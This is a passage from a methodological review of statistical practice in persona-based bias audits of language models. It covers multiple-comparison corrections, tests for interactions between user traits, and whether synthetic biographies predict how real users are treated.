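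In their multiple-choice test, Sorokovikova and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction within small families, counting only the pairs within each group of personas (one for sex, six for ethnicity, three for type of migrant). Five of the 720 comparisons were significant before the correction and two after it. Five is surprisingly few, since chance alone should produce up to 36 results below 0.05 in 720 tests. A count far below the number expected by chance suggests that the tests have little power. Here, each comparison used only 100 questions and the model gave nearly the same answers under every persona, so McNemar's test could rarely reach significance.

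An auditor should define each family of comparisons by the question it answers, before seeing the results. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of code generation with personas, declares 252 comparisons its primary family and treats other questions, such as whether personas change the main effect, as separate families. Abeliuk and colleagues corrected for the many words they tested within each comparison, but not across their nine subject areas, models and outcomes. They therefore call patterns across subject areas descriptive and recommend a procedure that controls false discoveries at each of these levels in turn. Families can grow very large when an auditor tests combinations of traits. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested 738 combinations under family-wise control.

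### Estimating all the disparities together

A hierarchical model replaces the list of separate verdicts with one analysis. It treats the disparities of all the personas as draws from a common distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, both estimated from the data. The estimate for persona $j$ is then a compromise between its own measured disparity $D_j$ and the mean:

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\,(D_j - \mu).$$

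Suppose the personas lose 1 point of accuracy on average, $\tau$ is 1 point and the standard error is 1.2 points. A persona with a measured loss of 5 points then has an estimated loss of 2.6 points, because a result that far from the others is probably partly luck. With more questions, the standard error shrinks and the estimate moves towards the measured value.

A hierarchical model suits results like GPT-4's six losses on SciQ, which range from 2.1 to 3.1 points. None of the six is significant after Holm's correction, although their similarity is informative. A hierarchical model would give an average loss of about 2.4 points, with little variation between users. However, it would have to include the uncertainty of the shared baseline. The six biographies are also close adaptations of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent texts. The method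 also needs enough personas to estimate $\tau$, and it can pull the estimate for a truly exceptional persona too close to the rest.

### Comparisons that nobody reports

A correction for multiple comparisons can only cover the tests an auditor reports. If someone tries 12 personas and publishes only the worst result, readers can't correct for the other 11. Even if the model treats all 12 alike, chance might move each persona's average score by a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The worst persona would then fall about 2 points below the overall average, and the best and worst would differ by about 4, on average. Trying several ways of coding refusals has the same effect. With four independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%.

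It also matters whether researchers choose a comparison before or after seeing the data. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose their countries based partly on earlier experience with the models, but they then collected new answers, so the choice doesn't make a false positive for Iran more likely. The list of topics that Claude refused to discuss with less educated foreigners is weaker evidence, because the team found the topics by reading the refusals. TruthfulQA alone has almost 40 categories, and some would show a gap by chance. The list is still a good source of hypotheses for a new audit. The preprint states that the team selected its examples of condescension at random, which is better than picking the most shocking ones.

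Gupta and colleagues tried five prompt wordings and kept the one that most reliably made the model mention the user's background. They explain this openly, and it is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether such mentions can happen at all. But their finding that 65.6% of replies had a culturally specific greeting comes from that wording, and typical use might produce far fewer.

Sorokovikova and colleagues did something similar with salary advice. After comparing individual traits, they combined those with the highest recommended salaries into a "Male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "Female Hispanic refugee". The difference was significant in 35 of 40 tests (87.5%), compared with 28% of the comparisons between single traits. The team rightly collected new answers for the combined personas, so that chance differences in the first comparisons would not inflate the result,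 but the 35 of 40 still describes the widest contrast they could build.

### An audit of advice on quitting smoking

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four questions about quitting smoking. They used twelve user personas, which combined four ages with three levels of claimed expertise. They ran each question five times per persona and model with an instruction to give everyone the same core facts, and five times without it, for a total of 2,880 replies. A program counted words, hedging phrases, referrals to a doctor or other authority, and mentions of seven kinds of fact.

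Twelve personas form 66 pairs. With six models and 11 outcomes (the seven facts, their total and the three other measures), that makes 4,356 possible comparisons in the replies without the instruction alone. The team tested none of these for significance. It tested only the effect of the instruction, which reached p < 0.05 in 21 of 24 combinations of model and outcome. The team mentions no correction, but 18 of the 21 p-values are below 0.001 and would survive a Bonferroni correction for the 24 tests.

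The paper says that the instruction narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults "with statistical significance", but those tests compare averages over all users, so they don't test the gap. In GPT-5.5, the share of replies to teenagers that named prescription drugs rose from 22% to 83%, and the gap between age groups shrank by 62 points. The test for naming prescription drugs was not significant, because the average over all users rose much less.

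The main finding about personas is that every model named prescription drugs less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, with gaps of 32 to 67 percentage points. Each gap is the highest rate among the four age groups minus the lowest, so it cannot be negative. With 60 replies per age group, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 13 points on average if the replies were independent, and more if repeated replies resembled one another. Comparing 16-year-olds with the average of the three adult groups avoids selecting the highest and lowest rates, and gives gaps of 22 to 65 points.

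The pattern still looks real, because teenagers had the lowest rate in all six models. If age made no difference, the same age group would have the lowest rate in all six about once in a thousand audits. The pattern may not be unfair, though, because these drugs are not recommended for minors in the United States, and the program counted a drug's name even when the reply advised against taking it.

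Yousefi and colleagues also report that self-described experts got fewer facts than novices in five of the six models. This is weak evidence, since six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The size of the gap in Claude Sonnet is more persuasive, with novices getting 4.17 of the seven facts on average and experts 2.74. They call the study exploratory and have published every reply, so others can run the missing tests.

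### Deciding before looking

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a persona audit, the plan should list the personas, templates, model versions and questions, the main outcome and how to code it, the statistical test, and the family of comparisons and how to correct for it. The auditor can still explore, but readers can tell which results come from planned analyses. Young and Matthews report that Vohra and Ravikiran preregistered an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage that changed only the applicant's name, and that none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Young and Matthews say they did not preregister their own analyses. Because a model's answers take only minutes to collect, an auditor could run the audit first and register the plan afterwards. Publishing the pilot data and the time of every request would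 make that harder.

An auditor can explore without planning every detail in advance by holding out some of the questions. The auditor sets aside half the questions at random, explores the rest freely, and then tests only the one or two most interesting disparities on the unused half. The correction has to cover only those final tests. Halving the number of questions makes the estimates less precise, raising the standard error by a factor of about 1.4. Holding out questions also doesn't correct for choosing an odd biography, because its peculiarities will affect the new questions too. For a claim about a group, the auditor should hold out biographies as well.

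A specification curve shows how a result varies across analysis choices that have no single right answer. Suppose an auditor could defend three definitions of refusal, four templates, two baselines and two ways of treating unfinished replies. The auditor runs all 48 combinations, sorts the disparities by size and plots them, marking which choices produced each one. If the disparity is between 2 and 4 points in nearly all of them, the choices hardly matter. If it exceeds 2 points only under one definition of refusal, the finding depends on that definition.

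The 48 results come from the same answers, so counting how many are significant would overstate the evidence. A better test is to swap the two personas' answers on a random subset of questions, recalculate all 48 results, and repeat this many times to see how often chance produces a median disparity at least as large as the observed one. The auditor still decides which analyses are defensible, and can hide a real disparity by adding enough analyses that are unlikely to detect it.

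## Testing whether two traits interact

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report "compounded negative effects" for users who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. This could mean that the disadvantages simply add up, so that a less educated Iranian suffers the loss from having little education plus the loss from being Iranian. It could also mean that the combination does harm beyond that sum, which is an interaction. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw was describing an interaction in 1989 when she called the intersectional experience "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", in a passage that Rahul and colleagues quote.

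If the disadvantages from two traits simply add up, an auditor can test each trait separately and predict how the model will treat people with both. Separate tests will miss part of the harm if the traits interact.

### Why "worse than either trait alone" is not enough

In the first section's invented accuracy table, less schooling lowered accuracy by 3 points and non-native English lowered it by 2, so simple addition predicted a 5-point loss for a user with both traits. That is more than the loss from either trait alone, as it always will be when two harmful effects simply add up. Even a 4-point loss would be more than either trait causes alone, although it is less than the sum. Rahul and colleagues found that several audits of language models nevertheless call a combination of traits intersectional when it fares worse than each of its parts.

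Another common mistake is to test one trait separately within each group and compare whether the results are significant. Suppose less schooling lowers accuracy by 2.8 points among non-native speakers and 1.3 points among native speakers, each with a standard error of 1 point. The p-values are about 0.005 and 0.2, so an auditor might report that schooling matters only for non-native speakers. But the two effects differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the difference. Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, uses the same pair of p-values to show that the problem also affects results that aren't close to the significance threshold.

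Researchers often claim an interaction that no suitable test supports, even when it is their main finding. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex. Only 24% backed the claim with a suitable test. In 55.5%, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a significant result in one sex but not the other as evidence of a difference. In another 9%, they had tested the interaction and found it non-significant, but still claimed it in the title.

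### Whether disadvantages compounded in the MIT study

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared each biography with the bare question, and men with women, but did not test whether education and country interact, meaning whether the effect of education differed between countries. Their published percentages are enough to estimate this interaction for the second set of biographies, which varied education in the United States and Iran. It is the difference in accuracy between the less educated Iranian and the less educated American, minus the same difference for the more educated pair. A negative number means that accuracy for the less educated Iranian was lower than adding the separate effects of education and country would predict. The standard errors below count each question once and ignore the pairing, so they are probably too large.

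| Model | TruthfulQA interaction (standard error) | SciQ interaction (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | −8.7 (3.1) | −23.1 (2.0) |
| GPT-4 | +0.6 (2.8) | −1.4 (1.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | +4.5 (3.5) | −17.8 (2.8) |

Claude shows a strong interaction on SciQ. If the effects of education and country simply added together, its accuracy for the less educated Iranian persona would be 92.4%, but it was 69.3%. GPT-4 shows no sign of an interaction. Llama 3's interaction on SciQ is also far beyond chance, but "compounded" is the wrong word for it, because less schooling raised accuracy by 7 points for the American persona and lowered it by 11 for the Iranian one.

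The third set of biographies provides a partial check. On SciQ, Claude again shows an interaction between low education and being foreign, of about 9 points for both Iran and China. On TruthfulQA, the interaction for Iran is in the opposite direction. Claude's accuracy for less educated Iranians is 4.6 points higher than adding the two separate effects would predict, though chance could explain that. The evidence for compounding in Claude's accuracy is therefore good for science questions and weak for TruthfulQA.

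Claude's refusals follow a similar pattern to its SciQ scores. If the effects of the two traits simply added together, Claude would refuse less educated foreigners about 3.5% of the time, based on its rates for the other three types of user. It refused them 10.9% of the time.

### The answer can depend on the scale

Suppose a model refuses 2% of questions from users with neither trait, 4% from users with less schooling, 5% from non-native speakers and 10% from users with both. Whether the traits interact depends on how the auditor combines their separate effects. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for three scales, which produce these results:

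| Scale | Predicted refusal rate with both traits | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4 + 5 − 2 = 7% | 3 points |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 2% × 2 × 2.5 = 10% | None |
| Odds | 9.7% | Odds 3% higher than predicted |

The odds are the number of refusals per answer. With less schooling they are 0.04/0.96, or 0.0417, with non-native English 0.0526, and with neither trait 0.0204. If each trait multiplies the odds by its own factor, the predicted odds with both traits are

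$$\frac{0.0417 \times 0.0526}{0.0204} = 0.107,$$

which is a refusal rate of 9.7%. Adding effects on the log-odds scale is the same as multiplying the odds, so an analysis on that scale would find almost no interaction in these data.

This matters in practice because the standard analyses use different scales and can give different estimates of the interaction, both of them correct. The mixed-effects model in the section on counting works with log odds. If an auditor adds an interaction term to it, the estimate will be close to zero. A linear regression on the same refusals, coded 0 and 1, will give an estimate of 3 points.

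Changing the scale can even reverse the sign of the interaction. If the model refused users with both traits 8% of the time, that rate would be 1 percentage point higher than addition predicts but lower than multiplying the odds predicts. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that two factors that both affect an outcome always interact on at least one scale, so an auditor who reports that two traits don't interact has to name the scale.

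Some interactions remain under any change of scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a transformation that keeps the scores in order can remove an interaction only if the lines on a graph of the results don't cross. Llama 3's lines on SciQ cross, because less schooling raised accuracy for one user and lowered it for the other. Such a transformation can't change which score is higher, so it can't uncross them. Claude's lines on SciQ also cross, because it scored 0.7 points higher for the Iranian user than for the American when both were more educated, and far lower when both were less educated. Chance could explain the 0.7-point gap, but the usual change of scale makes almost no difference anyway. Multiplying the odds predicts 92.7% accuracy for the less educated Iranian user, almost the same as addition, and the two predictions are also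 nearly identical for Claude's refusals.

Percentage points are the natural scale for claims about how many people a model underserves. In the example, removing the effect of schooling would prevent 20 refusals per 1,000 questions from native speakers and 50 per 1,000 from non-native speakers. A company deciding where to act needs those numbers because the ratio is the same (a factor of two) for both groups. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, a public health paper, also considers the additive scale more relevant for deciding where to intervene.

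For claims about how the model works, it can be better to start by assuming that the traits' effects multiply. Suppose the model refuses in two stages. It treats 10% of questions as sensitive, then declines 20% of those, which gives the 2% baseline. Less schooling doubles the share it treats as sensitive to 20%, and non-native English raises the share of those it declines to 50%. With both traits, it refuses 20% × 50%, or 10%, of questions. Adding the traits' separate effects to the baseline would give 7%. The 3 extra points are real refusals, but the model has no special reaction to the combination. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends a multiplicative scale for staged mechanisms like this one and an additive scale for public health.

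Crenshaw's phrase about the sum implies the additive scale, so that should be the main analysis for most claims about compounding. Auditors should choose it in advance and report the odds as well. With ratios of rates, unlike odds or percentage points, whether there is an interaction can depend on whether the auditor counts refusals or answers. In the example, the refusal rates multiply exactly, but the answer rates do not (they are 98%, 96%, 95% and 90%, where multiplication predicts 93.1% for users with both traits).

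### Why interactions need so much data

An interaction is a difference between differences, so it is noisier than either effect alone. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman derives how much noisier. Take $N$ observations with standard deviation $\sigma$, divided equally among the four combinations of two traits. A main effect compares the averages of two halves of the data, while the interaction combines the averages of four quarters:

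$$SE_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad SE_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{4 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so testing the interaction with the same power takes 4², or 16, times as many observations.

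An audit with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. When it did detect one, its estimate of the interaction would be more than three times too large on average.

The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. If the two are equal, as in the invented table of accuracies in the first section, the factor is 4. If one trait matters only in combination with the other, the interaction is twice the main effect and needs no extra data. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, argues that balanced experiments detect interactions as easily as main effects. Its arithmetic is consistent with Gelman's because it measures both on a standardised scale, where "equal" effects mean an interaction twice as large in the original units. The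 disagreement is about what size of interaction to expect.

In the refusal example, less schooling adds 2 points for native speakers and 5 for non-native speakers, a main effect of 3.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an auditor would need about 310 questions for each of the four users. Detecting the 3-point interaction would take about 1,700, and an interaction of 1.75 points, half the main effect, about 5,000. These figures ignore the pairing of questions. To use it, the auditor can calculate the interaction separately for each question,

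$$e_i = y_i^{\text{both}} - y_i^{\text{schooling}} - y_i^{\text{English}} + y_i^{\text{neither}},$$

and then apply the paired standard error from the first section to the values of $e_i$.

A two-persona audit rarely has enough data to show that another trait changes the disparity. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the example of a two-group study with 100 participants. If a second factor reduces the effect by 70%, a study needs 800 participants to detect that reduction with the same power as the original.

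Asking more questions doesn't make up for using too few biographies. If each of the four combinations has its own $B$ biographies, and scores vary between biographies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_B$, this variation adds $4\sigma_B^2/B$ to the variance of the interaction. With the 3-point standard deviation used earlier and one biography per combination, that alone gives a standard error of 6 points. With an error that large, Claude's 23-point interaction on SciQ is still convincing, but its 8.7-point interaction on TruthfulQA is not.

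### Screening hundreds of combinations

Searching for interactions among many traits and outcomes requires a way to combine outcomes as well as traits, such as the one Rahul and colleagues developed in *LLM GerryMandering*. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. They had 14 models rate each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. They tested 738 pairs of traits, such as transgender and queer, leaving out pairs shared by fewer than 50 of the fictional people.

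The usual criterion can be met even when two traits don't interact. Suppose that, compared with a Hindu man, a model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects only add up, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her distance from the Hindu man is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points, which is more than the distance for either trait alone, so she meets the criterion.

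The team proved how general this is. Write each trait's effect as an arrow $u$ or $v$, with one coordinate per outcome, and let $v$ be the shorter. With simple addition, the combined arrow is longer than $u$ whenever

$$u \cdot v > -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v \rVert^2.$$

For arrows of equal length, that means any angle below 120 degrees. At wider angles the effects partly cancel, so the person ends up close to the reference point and the criterion can miss a real interaction.

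Rahul and colleagues therefore measure the distance from what addition predicts. They fit a regression in which every value of all six attributes has its own effect and there are no interaction terms. Including all six matters because a group that happened to contain more poor people would otherwise seem to show an interaction. For each pair of traits, they take the $n$ people who have both and average their residuals $r_1, \dots, r_n$ (each person's actual ratings minus the predicted ones). The length of that average is the additive residual distance:

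$$\delta = \lVert \bar{r} \rVert, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{n}.$$

Chance alone makes this distance greater than zero, especially for small groups. To find out how large it would be without interactions, the team used a method named after the statisticians Freedman and Lane:

1. Keep each person's predicted ratings, which contain the separate effects of the traits.
2. Flip the sign of each person's residuals at random and add them back to the predictions. An interaction pushes the residuals of a group in one direction, so random flips cancel it.
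3. Refit the regression and recalculate all 738 distances.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times.

The team then standardised each distance by its own mean and standard deviation, which makes large and small groups comparable. They recorded the largest of the 738 standardised distances in each simulated dataset. A pair counts as significant if its real distance exceeds 95% of these maxima. This rule is designed to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%.

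Audits that use the older criterion often shuffle the identities among the people instead. Shuffling removes the separate effects of the traits along with any interaction, so a significant result shows only that identity matters in some way.

### How the methods compared

To test the methods, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from real model answers, keeping each trait's separate effect but removing every interaction. The older criterion with shuffled identities flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, all of them false positives, while the new method flagged an average of 0.09.

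The team then planted known interactions. The older criterion detected 32% of them and the new method 84%. Both used the Freedman–Lane simulation, which had already fixed the older criterion's false alarms, so the remaining gap comes from the older criterion measuring the wrong distance. When a small planted interaction pointed at a right angle to the combined separate effects, the older criterion never detected it, while the new method detected it 53% of the time. When it pointed in the same direction as those effects, the older criterion did slightly better, detecting it 43% of the time against 38% for the new method.

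The gap between 84% and 32% probably overstates the new method's advantage. The planted interactions copied a pattern that the method had found in real answers, and the team acknowledges that this made the comparison unfair.

The next table first shows the share of interaction-free datasets with at least one false alarm. It then shows the share of planted interactions found and the precision in a harder test, where answers were rounded to whole numbers on a rating scale and the team planted very large interactions in five randomly chosen pairs.

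| Method | False alarms, continuous answers | False alarms, rounded answers | Interactions found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive residual distance | 8.7% | 20.0% | 78.1% | 0.72 |
| Older criterion, shuffled identities | 100% | 100% | 66.0% | 0.18 |
| Older criterion, Freedman–Lane | 2.7% | 5.3% | 69.2% | 0.98 |
| Regression per item, ordinary errors | 36.0% | 100% | 85.9% | 0.20 |
| Regression per item, robust errors | 9.3% | 99.3% | 58.8% | 0.20 |
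| MAIHDA | Not run | 96.7% | 76.0% | 0.28 |
| PERMANOVA | Not run | 73.3% | 72.7% | 0.02 |

Per-item regression fits a separate interaction term for each questionnaire item, and its robust version allows the noise level to differ between groups. MAIHDA, a method from epidemiology, adds a random effect for each subgroup to an additive model. PERMANOVA tests a pair of attributes, such as gender and orientation, as a whole, so it can't identify which combination of their values is responsible for an interaction. The team ran MAIHDA and PERMANOVA on only 30 datasets because both are slow.

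The new method clearly beats the published alternatives on rounded answers, but its lead over the repaired older criterion is smaller. With planted interactions this large, it detected somewhat more of them than the repaired criterion did, but it also raised more false alarms. With interactions half the size, it detected 29.5% of them, while the repaired criterion detected only 5.2%.

Per-item regression did better than the new method when the whole interaction was in one item, because the new method averages over all the items, which dilutes the interaction. On continuous answers, the robust version of the regression found 97% of these interactions, against 53% for the new method, though about half of the regression's flags were false. Most persona audits have only one or two main outcomes, such as accuracy and refusals. With four matched users and one outcome, the auditor can calculate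 the interaction for each question without using a distance.

Rahul and colleagues also tried HInter, a rule that reports hidden bias when changing two identity words changes an answer but changing either word alone does not. It flagged every contrast in every model, and nearly every item in simulated data where the effects were purely additive. Two small effects can easily trigger the rule without interacting. Suppose a model's underlying score is 2.2, scores above 2.5 round up to 3, and each trait adds 0.2. Either trait alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both give 2.6, which rounds to 3.

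This rounding also explains the extra false alarms in the table. The underlying effects are additive, but rounding creates a real interaction in the answers. The 20% for the new method excludes flags on pairs where rounding alone should produce a detectable interaction. If those flags count as false, as the team's preregistered plan implies, the rate is 40%. When the team kept the rounding noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the rate returned to 4.7%, so the test itself works. Auditors who count correct answers or refusals face the same problem of scale, because those measures are even coarser, with only two values.

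### What the audit of 14 models found

The new method flagged an average of 3.0% of the 738 pairs in the 13 open models, or about 22 per model, when applied to the nine personality and symptom scores. The older criterion with shuffled identities flagged 7.1%, or 52. Only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists, so the older list contained many likely false positives and missed interactions that the new method found. The new method flagged a higher share, 7.5%, when the team analysed individual questionnaire items instead of the nine scores.

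Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the most flags in every model, but the effects were small. A typical model rated a queer transgender person 0.28 points less anxious, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The flags within this group are related, because one strong interaction shifts the predictions for other pairs. When the team added the transgender–queer interaction to the regression, the man–queer interaction remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models that had shown it.

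Individual flags were unreliable. When five models rated a new sample of 5,000 people, only about half of the flagged pairs were significant again, although nearly all of the main gender and orientation results held up.

A second experiment is a better template for most persona audits. The team wrote four versions of each description that differed only in two labels, and calculated the interaction within each set of four. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction in all 13 open models. Changing "Brahmin" to "Dalit" and "rich" to "poor working class" produced one in 12 of them. The main analysis couldn't test this second combination because it had too few people in these groups. For comparison, the team also changed "adult" to "senior citizen" and "middle class" to "upper middle class", two small changes that it didn't expect to interact.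 The interaction between gender and orientation was about five times as large as the one between these two changes.

The direction of the interactions was much less stable than their location. With the original wording, 10 of the 13 models rated queer transgender people as less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Of the 12 models tested with other wordings, 7 showed this pattern with the original wording, but only 5 did with one rewording and 1 with the other. The same two traits could therefore seem to compound or offset each other depending on the wording.

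The models in this study rated third parties, so a flag shows that a model attributes unexpected traits to someone, not that it gives a user worse answers. An auditor testing user personas can use the same sets of four, with many base biographies and several templates. To support the claim that disadvantages compound, the interaction must differ from zero and point in the harmful direction across those templates.

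## Whether synthetic biographies predict the treatment of real users

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment. For a persona audit, it depends on whether the model treats real people with the same traits as it treats the invented ones. Choosing good cues, varying the templates and counting the observations correctly don't guarantee this. In the MIT study, for example, GPT-4 wrote the Russian villager's biography, and the questions after it came from published tests.

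### What a successful prediction would look like

To test whether synthetic biographies predict how a model treats real users, an auditor would need requests from real people, a record of those people's traits, and a score for each answer. The auditor would then run an ordinary persona audit with invented members of the same groups and compare the disparities. If the biographies predict well, the disparities should match in both direction and size. If the audit shows a loss of 10 points for people who left school early, but real early leavers lose 2, the audit has overstated the harm fivefold.

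The comparison is difficult because real groups also ask different questions. Suppose that every request is either easy or hard (the figures are invented):

| | Share of easy requests | Correct on easy requests | Correct on hard requests | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 95% | 75% | 89% |
| Group B | 40% | 93% | 73% | 81% |

The observed gap is 8 points, but on requests of the same kind the model is only 2 points less accurate for group B. The other 6 points arise because group B asks more hard questions. If $w_{Ak}$ is the share of group A's requests that are of kind $k$, and $y_{Ak}$ is the model's accuracy on them, the gap splits into

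$$\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B = \sum_k w_{Bk}\,(y_{Ak} - y_{Bk}) + \sum_k (w_{Ak} - w_{Bk})\,y_{Ak}.$$

The left sum is the difference in treatment, and the right sum is the difference in requests. A persona audit gives both personas the same questions, so it can only estimate the difference in treatment. The two differences can have opposite signs. If the groups swapped their shares of easy requests, the model would answer 87% of group B's requests correctly and 83% of group A's, even though it would still be less accurate for group B on every kind of request.

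Auditors have to use judgement to decide which requests are of the same kind. If group B's questions are hard only because people phrase them less clearly, one auditor might call that a difference in requests, while another might expect a good assistant to handle the unclear phrasing.

A study of real users also needs many people, because two people rarely send the same request, so the auditor can't pair their requests. If accuracy is around 80% and each person asks one question, the auditor needs about 2,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, compared with about 1,010 questions for the paired audit in the section on counting. If each person asked six questions, and the results for the same person's questions had a correlation of 0.1, about 700 people per group would be enough. Someone would still have to grade the answers, since real requests don't come with an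 answer key.

The studies below take shortcuts. Each keeps some part of the situation real and simulates the rest.

### Stated identities against real conversations

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, compares six cues, one of which is a real person's past conversation with a chatbot. Another is a synthetic conversation written by a language model. The other four are a name or a stated identity, such as "I am Hispanic", placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). Each of the ten personas has only one trait, which is one of three genders, four racial or ethnic groups, or three age groups.

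Seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, answered 1,666 questions. Some asked for medical, legal or salary advice, or asked whether the user qualified for a government benefit. Others asked whether a medical claim was true, asked for a text on a political issue, or came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The study used five versions of each cue and collected three answers to each prompt, for a total of 10.5 million responses.

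The real conversations came from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 chats whose participants had reported their age, gender and ethnicity. Weeber and colleagues consider these conversations the most realistic cue, because a model's input always includes the user's earlier writing once a chat goes beyond the first message.

The team tested for differences between personas in 24 combinations of task and trait. When the user stated the identity, 20 combinations showed a significant difference at the 1% level, compared with 9 for real conversations and only 1 for names in the system prompt. Another cue reproduced the exact pattern found with real conversations in only 2 of those 9 combinations, and it was a different cue each time.

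The next table compares some of the gaps. They are in percentage points, except for salaries, and a positive number means the group named first has the higher value.

| Outcome | Groups | Identity stated by the user | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Reddit verdict | White, Black | +4.0 | −1.2 |
| Agreement with the Reddit verdict | Male, non-binary | +7.1 | +1.7 |
| Advice to seek medical care | White, Black | −8.9 | −1.3 |
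| Advice to seek medical care | Aged 18–34, 55 or over | −13.1 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Told they qualify for a benefit | Male, non-binary | −7.3 | −2.3 |
| Recommended salary | Aged 35–54, 55 or over | −\$2,155 | +\$666 |

An auditor who relied on stated identities would have reported that the models judged disputes more accurately for White users than for Black users. With real conversations, the models were more accurate for Black users.

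The published pairwise tests allow a rougher check on all the tasks. When the user stated the identity, 50 gaps between two personas were significant. With real conversations, 7 of those 50 were significant in the same direction, 5 were significant in the opposite direction, and 38 were not significant. Where both cues agreed, the gap was two to seven times as large with the stated identity as with real conversations. Ignoring significance, the direction matched in 23 of the 50 cases, which is no better than chance. It matched in 12 of 15 cases for gender, 8 of 25 for race, and 3 of 10 for age. Many of the pairs overlap, so these are far fewer than 50 independent tests.

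The real conversations are a weak standard, though, because the team used only five for each persona and counted every answer as a separate observation. On a task with 500 questions, each persona's 52,500 answers came from just five conversations, and a different five might well have reversed the smaller gaps. This doesn't explain why stated identities had more effect. Accidental differences between conversations should have produced extra significant results for the real conversations, but these still produced fewer than half as many as the stated identities.

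Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues, but these compare the answers themselves rather than the gaps. A question with an obvious answer gets that answer under every cue, so the correlations would be high even if the gaps under different cues were unrelated.

### Why a stated identity may exaggerate

The team's main explanation is that a model treats an unprompted statement like "I am 60 years old" as a request for an answer suited to a 60-year-old. People tend to do the same, since few would mention their age if it didn't matter. The statement also comes right before the question, which may give it more influence than text in the system prompt. Names and past conversations don't imply such a request, and models often fail to infer the user's group from them. Tonneau and colleagues also found this failure.

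The exaggeration applies only to users who don't state their identity. If someone writes "I am 60 years old" before describing a symptom, the 13-point gap in the table is a fair estimate of what these models do. Treating that person differently may even be medically appropriate, though doctors had checked that the right answers to these questions didn't depend on who was asking.

Real conversations could also understate the effect. The team picked only conversations in which users didn't mention their demographics, though some real users do. After the conversation, every persona asked the same question in the same words, so the test excluded any effect of how people phrase their own questions.

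### Real requests with different names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations, discarded those that revealed the user's name, gender or race, and generated new answers while varying the name in the user's profile. The requests therefore have the topics and wording of ordinary use, but the names are fictional, and nobody recorded who wrote each request.

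ChatGPT often receives the user's name as a cue. At the time of the study, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats, and the most common single entry in its memory was "User's name is" followed by the name.

GPT-4o mini answered 100,000 random English requests, and GPT-4o rated the answers for accuracy, clarity, tone and six other qualities. The ratings differed by less than 0.1% between male and female names and by at most 0.15% between racial groups. None of these differences was significant.

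The study also measured harmful stereotypes. When a user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", ChatGPT took the abbreviation to mean electrical and computer engineering 95% of the time for Anthony but only about half the time for Ashley, who otherwise got ideas for early childhood education. GPT-4o looked at pairs of answers, without knowing which name had received which, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Random variation alone will sometimes produce such a pair, so the team subtracted the rate of reversed pairs:

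$$H = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reversed stereotype}).$$

If Anthony and Ashley had the same chance of getting each kind of project, $H$ would be zero.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of harmful stereotypes of around 0.1% overall and up to about 1% in some subject areas with older models. It also reports that fewer than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the second is a share of the differences, not of all requests.

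To check GPT-4o's judgements, Eloundou and colleagues had 40 people rate each of about 50 pairs of answers for every comparison:

| Comparison | Correlation with the average human rating | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
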